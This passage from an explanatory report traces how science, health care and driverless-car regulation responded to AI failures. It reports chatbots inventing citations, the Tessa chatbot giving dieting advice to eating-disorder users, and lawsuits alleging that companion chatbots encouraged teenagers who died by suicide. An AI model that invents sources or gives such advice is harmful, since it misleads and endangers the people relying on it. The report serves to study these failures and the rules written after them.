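The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, began to rise in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024, about a year after *Mata* became news. More researchers were using AI by then, and newer tools could search for sources and write the citations. If users had become more careful, it was not enough to offset the growth in use.

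Most of the growth came from papers where a small share of the references had no match. Papers with at least half their references unmatched became only slightly more common, so a few reckless authors could not have produced this pattern. An author who checks only a handful of references could easily miss a fake one.

Even AI researchers made the same mistake. Nature (2026) described an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. About 0.3 percent of the 2024 papers and 2.6 percent of the 2025 papers had at least one potentially invented citation. Many of these researchers must have known that language models hallucinate, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their errors.

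### What moderators and journals caught

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references. Yin's team obtained 30,981 manuscripts they had rejected and found far more invented references in them than in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8 percent of the fake references got through. The moderators probably stopped the rest because the manuscripts were poor in other ways.

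When 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references were published in journals, 85.3 percent of the invented references were still present, so editing and peer review had removed only about one in seven. Journals may catch more than this, because the comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected and never published. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had fewer fakes than the others, but in the broad middle range a journal's influence made no clear difference.

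Publishers' rules mostly require authors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added both requirements in May 2023, the month *Mata* became news. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, adopted similar rules for its 2026 meeting, with rejection as a possible penalty. GPTZero still found more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to the conference. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began accepting survey articles and position papers only after peer review. That should reduce the number of low-quality submissions, but it relies on the same kind of review that did not remove most of the fake references in Yin's sample.

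He and Bu (2026) concluded in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that journals' AI policies had failed to curb the growth of AI-assisted writing. An author can use AI and still check every source, so we can't infer from this whether the policies reduced invented references. Yin's data end in August 2025, too early to test the newer rules.

Publishers could automatically look up every reference before accepting a paper. Yin's team thinks such checks could greatly reduce the number of nonexistent sources, although they would not catch real sources that fail to support a claim. The checks become less reliable the longer publishers wait, because Google Scholar already lists a growing number of nonexistent works that other papers cite. Someone who searches for a fake title may find one of these listings and conclude that the source is real.

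### Why the lesson traveled poorly

Each profession learns mainly from its own news. Bauder's precedents for the reading list were *Sports Illustrated*, which had published product reviews under the names of nonexistent authors, and the newspaper company Gannett, which had paused an experiment with AI sports stories. The *Sun-Times* called its own failure a learning moment for "all journalism organizations". Readers outside journalism could reasonably conclude that the failure did not concern them, as they could with a story about careless lawyers.

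Each field also has its own penalties. A judge can fine a lawyer for a false citation, but no court or licensing board does the same to a management consultant. Deloitte lost part of a fee, Buscaglia lost his job, and the South African officials faced disciplinary hearings. Those penalties give people in other fields little reason to worry.

Lawyers also have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers reported the missing cases 14 days after the brief was filed. Questions about Deloitte's report came seven weeks after the date on its cover, and KPMG's report stayed online for months. Someone whose reports few people read closely may get away with invented sources several times, and each success makes checking seem less necessary.

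Some sources are also harder to check than others, though this explains only some of these failures. KPMG's citations had no web addresses and often gave the wrong title, so tracing them took considerable work. Yin's team expects invented material to be more common and harder to detect in government reports and company documents than in science, where most sources are indexed. But Buscaglia could have checked his books on any bookseller's website, and scientists have some of the best search tools of any profession, so errors also get through when checking is easy but nobody does it.

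Another difficulty is that different tasks can lead to the same failure. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to find cases, while Deloitte's staff asked AI to tidy up citations they already had, and the South African officials used it for editing. Someone who had learned never to do research with a chatbot could still have felt safe using one to format a bibliography. To recognize the danger, they would have needed to know that a language model can change or invent a source whenever it writes one.

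In several of the cases, people also assumed that a document that looked finished had already been checked by someone else. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, the *Sun-Times* trusted King Features, and South Africa's draft passed through several stages of review without anyone flagging the references. That assumption has little to do with law or even with AI, and a rule that only tells lawyers to verify the cases they cite would not change it.

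### Shared tools and demanding clients

Professions can also learn from each other's mistakes through people who deal with many of them. GPTZero used the same software to find fake citations in government reports, conference papers and consulting reports. A consultant who has never read a legal opinion may still start checking sources if an outsider with software can expose fake ones. So far this pressure has mostly come after publication, and the recent run of scandals is partly a result of GPTZero's decision to look for them.

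Clients can act earlier. Australia's Department of Finance changed the contract documents that government agencies use to hire consultants and other outside staff. An agency must now either refuse or consent to a supplier's use of AI. If it consents, the supplier may use only AI systems the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. These terms apply to any use of AI, even formatting footnotes, and to all suppliers, whether or not they know about Deloitte's mistake.

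The government had begun this change before the Deloitte affair, which probably sped it up. *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) described optional AI clauses for government contracts on July 1, three days before the date on Deloitte's report. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reported that, after the scandal, the government announced that suppliers on its main consulting and staffing panels would have to declare any planned use of AI when they bid for work. As with Judge Starr's standing order, a well-known failure strengthened a rule that people were already writing.

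Contracts still depend partly on what suppliers choose to reveal. The employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analyzing computer code, but Deloitte used other AI tools for the citations. The firm later had to correct its claim that it had told the department about its AI use, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025). Under the new terms, a client could ask for the supplier's records of its AI use and compare them with the finished report, but someone would still have to open the cited sources to check them.

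## How did health care respond to chatbot errors and deaths?

In health care, patients often rely on chatbots with no professional involved, so a licensing board has nobody to discipline when a teenager confides in an app. Legislators responded to the best-known failures mainly by regulating products. One state also placed new limits on therapists, for reasons that had little to do with those failures. Few of the new rules deal with wrong doses, missed diagnoses or errors in medical records.

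### Diet advice from an eating disorder charity

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered on its website. The researchers who built it gave it only prewritten answers because they thought AI was not ready for people at risk of eating disorders. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that could write new answers.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her she could lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Maxwell posted about it and sent the charity screenshots. The charity took Tessa down less than 24 hours later, on May 30. It was already in the news for closing its telephone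 helpline, which probably helped the story spread.

Nobody disputes that Tessa gave this advice. The charity's chief executive said Cass had never told her about the new feature, while the head of Cass said the contract included it. The report names no patient who became ill from the advice, so the incident may have been a near miss.

The head of another eating disorder organization had already complained in October 2022 that Tessa was telling her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, and that wording soon disappeared. Cass said it also corrected an answer from the new feature in early 2023. Each correction removed a bad answer but left the system that produced it running. Withdrawing Tessa stopped all its errors but did not address a wider problem: a supplier can change a product after experts have tested it.

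### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, alleging that the company had used addictive features and sexual content to hold his attention, and that the chatbot had encouraged him to "come home" to it just before he died. The published messages also include an earlier exchange in which he mentioned suicide and the chatbot, still in character, told him not to talk like that.

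No court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's founders, agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The federal court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

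Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26 for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. They also say the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

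OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November court filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Even if both statements are accurate, his parents could still be right, because a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline many times and do harm in between. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* called it an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

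Nine days after the Raines sued, an analysis for California legislators stated as fact that ChatGPT had coached a teenager to take his own life. Kasperson and Slovic described this kind of amplification.

### A poisoning with no chat log

The third case involved an ordinary factual question. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that his doctors traced the symptoms to bromide, a chemical found in many sedatives a century ago. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, bought online, to remove chloride from his diet. The bromide level in his blood was 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

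The diagnosis is well established, but ChatGPT's role is less certain. The man said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. His doctors never saw the conversation, but they thought the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

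The journal published the report on August 5, 2025. OpenAI responded by pointing a reporter to its terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The doctors advised their colleagues to consider AI when asking patients where they get health information. Following this advice takes almost no effort and could also reveal mistakes unrelated to bromide.

### Which bills came before the cases?

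Both of the main state bills of 2025 were in progress before Raine died, though news reports and politicians often connect a new law to the most recent tragedy.

| Response | First formal step | Completed | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois limits on AI therapy | Filed January 27, 2025 | Signed August 1, 2025 | After Garcia's suit, before the bromide report and the Raine suit |
| California's companion chatbot law | Introduced January 30, 2025 | Signed October 13, 2025 | After Garcia's suit, before Raine's death |
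| FDA advisory meeting | Announced September 12, 2025 | Held November 6, 2025 | Announced 17 days after the Raine suit |

The evidence for a causal link is strongest in California. The *New York Times* reported Setzer's death on October 23, 2024, and state senator Steve Padilla introduced his bill 99 days later. He said the death had made the danger evident, according to the legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025). The same analysis describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. That story was 22 months old when Padilla introduced the bill, and nobody had campaigned about it in California. Garcia, however, held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings, according to his office in *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

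In August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine's death to press for the bill's passage, though the death can't have inspired the bill. Amendments on September 4 weakened the bill. They replaced outside audits with reports by the companies themselves, exempted some video games and smart speakers, and kept the regular reminders that a chatbot is not human only for users the company knows are minors. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and warned that parents would get a false sense of protection.

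The Senate had passed an earlier version by 28 votes to 5 and passed the final one by 33 to 3. Senators may have responded to Raine's death or to the concessions, and the vote totals don't show how much each mattered. The publicity did not protect the stricter provisions. California was also not quite first, despite the title of Padilla's press release. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) notes that New York had enacted similar disclosure and safety rules earlier in 2025.

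Illinois gave different reasons for prohibiting AI therapy. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), from the state's licensing department, cites a 2024 legislative hearing, rising concern about young people's use of chatbots, and a news report about a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth to get through this week". The chatbot gave that advice to a fictional former addict in a test, so the state justified the law partly with an error that harmed nobody. The document does not mention any suicide.

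The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers helped develop the act, and the department wrote that the law would protect therapists' jobs as well as patients. Therapists know a lot about what can go wrong in therapy, but they also gain from a ban on a cheaper competitor. The bill history in *HB1806* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025) shows no recorded votes against it in either chamber.

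The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was already examining generative AI before the Raine suit. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee spent its November 2024 meeting on medical devices that use the technology. The FDA announced the committee's next meeting, on generative AI mental health devices, in *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), less than three weeks after the suit. *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices*, by the law firm Covington (2025), linked the choice of mental health to growing state and federal attention, and gave Illinois as an example.

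### Rules for products and rules for therapists

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to companies that offer companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Since January 1, 2026, these companies have needed a protocol for keeping their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

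After the governor signed the law, Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The law doesn't guarantee that, because it requires a protocol rather than a result. The only specific step it lists is a referral, and OpenAI says ChatGPT had already directed Raine to help more than 100 times. If that is true, a company could take that step and still have a case like his. Whether the law covers ChatGPT is also arguable. Technology trade groups complained that the definition was broad enough to include general chatbots, while the legislature's analysis contrasted ChatGPT with products sold as companions.

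Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Illinois General Assembly) restricts both AI products and therapists. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent decisions or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. An amendment removed physicians from the definition of a licensed professional, so the limits on therapists do not apply to psychiatrists.

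The act also exempts self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. A company can probably avoid the act by calling its product a companion or a wellness tool. Setzer's chatbot was playing a fictional character, and ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the act might not have covered either product in the two famous suicide cases. It does cover a licensed counselor who lets software run a session, but none of the famous cases involved that.

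Professional associations have mostly directed their advice at regulators and the public. In early 2025 the chief executive of the American Psychological Association cited lawsuits against Character.AI when he warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. In November the association issued a health advisory against relying on chatbots for psychological treatment. At the FDA meeting that month, its representative, Vaile Wright, asked for stronger evidence requirements and a public list of cleared mental health tools. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association called for human oversight and restricted access to high-risk uses.

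Trainum also said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented a randomized trial in which his team's chatbot, Therabot, reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Jacobson's staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. A commercial app with millions of users would struggle to do that. Still, if purpose-built tools work, a broad ban on AI therapy could leave people without help, and that harm would be hard to see, as it was when Ontario doctors withheld warfarin.

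### What the FDA's advisers considered

The FDA committee produced the most thorough list of possible failures, but only for a narrow group of products. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by excluding generally available AI tools from the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). This excluded the chatbots in all the lawsuits. None of the more than 1,200 AI medical devices the agency had authorized used generative AI for mental health, so the committee discussed hypothetical devices that did.

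The first was a chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members thought it could shorten waiting times and reach more people, but they worried that it might miss signs of danger, give unsafe or invented advice, or change its behavior after an update, as Tessa did. They wanted trials that compared it with a stronger control than a waiting list and measured how often it missed a safety problem. They also wanted close monitoring after release.

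The FDA then asked about versions sold without a prescription. Members would consider one only for people with mild depression and an existing diagnosis. They saw far more risk in a device that diagnosed depression by itself, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. They said current systems could not do this reliably. For children, they wanted continuous supervision by clinicians and large trials.

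A month after California adopted its law on reminding users that a chatbot is not human, Bhatt asked whether such reminders keep users from treating a chatbot as a person. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may have to limit what these systems are allowed to do.

### The laws and lawsuits of 2026

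Later action focused on children. On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a set of child safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Raine's mother brought a photograph of her son to an event for the laws that day, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). The bills also covered social media and school laptops, so her son's case was only one of their causes.

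In October, New York banned 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including designs that encourage self-harm or present the chatbot as human. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must also verify users' ages and have until January 1, 2027, to comply. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) calls the restrictions farther-reaching, and they do go beyond California's original requirement of a protocol by banning specific behavior.

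On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those that states settled with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media. The lesson the states carried over from social media, like the new laws, is mainly about what technology does to young people, whereas the man with bromide poisoning was 60.

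### Wrong doses, missed diagnoses and AI-written notes

The parents of a woman with epilepsy also sued OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court has ruled on the allegation, but the case is a good test of the laws that followed the suicides because it concerns a chatbot accused of contributing to a death through bad medical advice.

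| Rule or advice | Suicide and self-harm | Wrong dose | Missed diagnosis | Error in AI-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, 2025 | If the product offers therapy | Only as part of therapy | Mental health only | Therapist is responsible; no required check |
| California SB 243, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| FDA committee's advice, 2025 | Yes, for medical devices | Yes, as unsafe advice from such devices | Yes, for such devices | No |

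California's original law does not mention medication, so the woman's parents relied on an older principle and accused ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. After *Mata*, judges could similarly rely on lawyers' general duty of accuracy, but a court is much less certain to apply a licensing law to software.

AI-written notes got little attention in any of these responses, although clinicians themselves use them. Illinois allows AI to prepare therapy notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must receive written notice and give consent. The therapist remains fully responsible for the notes, but the act does not require anyone to read them before they enter the record. Wright told the FDA committee that these note-taking tools might develop toward diagnosis, where an error could do more harm.

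No measurement yet shows that these responses changed what clinicians do or reduced harm to patients. California's first mandatory reports are due only after July 1, 2027. Companies will have to state how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, but not what happened to those users. A rise in referrals could mean better detection, more people in distress or more people using chatbots.

### A sepsis model that missed most cases

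The aftermath of a less dramatic failure, involving a model meant to warn hospital staff about sepsis, is better documented. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

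Researchers measured how well the Epic Sepsis Model separated patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. The missed cases amount to more than 1,600 hospital stays, although doctors may have recognized many of them without the model's help.

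Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The study didn't identify any patient who had died because of the model. The failure had little chance of becoming a focusing event because there was no grieving parent to testify and no single day when the harm occurred.

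Epic nevertheless released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Those changes address the assumption the Michigan team had criticized, rather than only adjusting the old formula. Epic may have already planned some of them, and other independent tests had also found the first version weak.

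In 2026 *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported scores between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. These scores were much higher than in the 2021 study, but the hospitals and methods differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the improvement. The new version still produced many false alerts, and its performance varied considerably between institutions.

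In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services also finalized a rule, known as HTI-1, that required makers of certified health record software to tell hospitals how they had developed and tested their predictive tools. The rule covered far more than sepsis tools. But disclosure does not make a hospital act on the information, and in late 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement.

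Hospitals seem to have learned less than Epic did. A hospital that tests each new model on its own patients would be protected against bad models for sepsis or anything else. National surveys, including one described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, now ask hospitals whether they do this. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that local evaluation was still limited, and the 2026 sepsis study notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them internally. That study measured only how well the new model predicts sepsis, not whether fewer patients now die of it.

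## How did crashes change the rules for driverless cars?

Investigators can reconstruct a driverless car's crash far more precisely than a chatbot conversation or a missed diagnosis, because the car records what its sensors detected and how its software responded. Two American crashes produced especially detailed records. Each company soon had software that would have avoided the same crash. Rules for everyone else took longer, and several were voluntary.

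### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with such a car. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second account of the crash.

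The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was more than enough time to stop. But the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

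With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that the car was about to hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such emergencies, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations of 20 versions of her movements, Volvo's system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

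The employee was there to catch what the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but her account did not match the records.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and held Uber responsible for the conditions that made it likely. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety department and rarely watched recordings from the cameras facing its operators. It also had reason to expect inattention, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable and they have to intervene less often.

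Uber had told regulators very little before the crash, because nobody required it to. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with a person in the car. The federal government invited companies to submit safety reports but did not evaluate them. Uber submitted its first report in November 2018, eight months after Herzberg's death. Uber did give the NTSB detailed data from the car.

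### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test on March 26. The company restarted in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Some changes were narrow fixes. The median where Herzberg started to cross had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and the city replaced it with rocks. Uber reprogrammed its software to account for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changed. When the company simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

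Uber also made changes that could help against failures nobody had seen yet. It left Volvo's emergency braking on as a backup, returned to two operators per car, and let any employee ask to halt testing over a safety concern. It hired experienced safety managers and made their department independent of the engineers. The NTSB thought these organizational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but Uber didn't expect to finish them until 2024. In December 2020, it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

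Other companies had less reason to change than Uber. Arizona suspended Uber but did not change its rules, so any other company could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. To get the state's permit, a company must explain how it will deal with tired or inattentive operators. Above 25 miles per hour, it must use two operators or give a single operator extra training. The permit is voluntary, although all six companies testing in the state had obtained one by late 2019.

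### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with nobody at the wheel. On October 2, 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from a legal report and an engineering report that Cruise commissioned.

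The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic trapped her in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software was tracking both of them but did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software repeatedly lost track of her. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have prevented the impact, but the software delayed braking by about half a second, and the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

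The car stopped less than two seconds later, then moved off again after a twentieth of a second. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was following its routine for pulling out of traffic. The car stopped early only because its wheel was slipping against the woman's legs. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote assistance workers connected to the car when it was already moving.

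Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for stalling in San Francisco traffic and obstructing emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise to design a car that moved out of the lane without waiting for a person's advice. This is conjecture, but if he is right, Cruise's response to one well-known failure contributed to a worse one.

### What Cruise left out

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with a state commission. Cruise planned to show officials a video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed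 their car for the first collision. Cruise did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.

Cruise sent a written report the same day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles. The report left out the dragging, and so did an update ten days after the crash. Yet Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting.

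Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose everything. The firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report's finding that employees knew and kept quiet is more credible, because it hurt the firm's clients. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

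California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, as it announced in *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In its order, the DMV said Cruise had not disclosed the second movement, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also reports a $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission.

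As in *Mata*, the concealment probably hurt Cruise more than the original mistake did. Koopman thinks the concealment was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. Executives at other companies could have learned from Cruise to be candid with regulators without learning anything about how a car should behave after a collision.

### A recall and an unfinished investigation

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that its vehicles have a safety defect, along with a remedy, which for a driverless car is often a software update. Cruise filed a recall for 950 cars on November 7, 36 days after the October 2 crash. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the company said that with the update its car "would have remained stationary" that day.

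Two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks had led NHTSA to investigate more broadly whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person.

The recall changed only what the car did after a collision. This would help when someone was lying in front of the car after a crash, but it would not stop the software from accelerating toward a person in a crosswalk or help it detect that a car in the next lane was about to hit somebody. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had issued the recall and no longer had any cars on public roads. It never announced whether the cars had driven carefully enough.

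### Crash reports, safety cases and tickets

NHTSA could penalize Cruise under the Standing General Order, which it had issued in June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash. The order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and to describe what happened before, during and after each one. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) connects the order to a more recent crash between a Tesla and a truck. The NTSB had also publicly criticized NHTSA's hands-off approach earlier in 2021.

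NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to every company and many kinds of crashes, but it sets no standard for how a car must drive. Reports under the order helped prompt the Cruise investigation, and Cruise also corrected its reports on four other crashes. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer requiring reports of some less serious ones.

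The order covers only crashes, which leaves a large gap. A driverless car that runs a red light and hits nobody has had a near miss, which some other industries would want reported. Reporting can also encourage the wrong behavior. California requires companies testing with a driver to disclose how often their software disengages. The NTSB noted a criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when a more cautious company would have it hand over control.

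A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It is meant to find problems before a crash. UL 4600, a voluntary standard published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless car should contain. Koopman helped write the standard and has an interest in its success, but the Cruise crash shows why something like it is needed. Cruise employees had called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through that kind of collision. Koopman argues that a methodical analysis of hazards should take precedence over developers' sense of what is reasonable. A company could still leave a hazard it finds absurd out of its safety case, so someone outside the company needs to check.

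In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require everyone testing automated cars to submit safety reports, and that NHTSA evaluate those reports. At the time, only 16 companies had submitted a voluntary report, while 62 held permits to test in California. After the Cruise crash, a Harvard team led by Mark Fagan similarly argued for outside verification. According to the Taubman Center's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles*, the team wanted regulators to let companies expand in phases, with detailed plans for responding to incidents.

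California made enforcement easier. Its police had no good way to ticket a car without a driver, but since July 1, 2026, they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. This covers many kinds of bad driving that don't cause a crash, if an officer sees them.

| Response | Date | Would it prevent the reported failure? | What else could it prevent? |
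|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's testing guidance | July 2018 | Probably | Other errors by test cars and their operators |
| Uber's backup braking and second operator | December 2018 | Probably | Other errors by Uber's software |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | If a company identifies the hazard | Any other hazard the company identifies |
| Federal crash-reporting order | June 2021 | Not directly | Repeats of any reported crash, if someone acts |
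| Cruise recall | November 2023 | Yes, the dragging | Other harmful movements after a collision |
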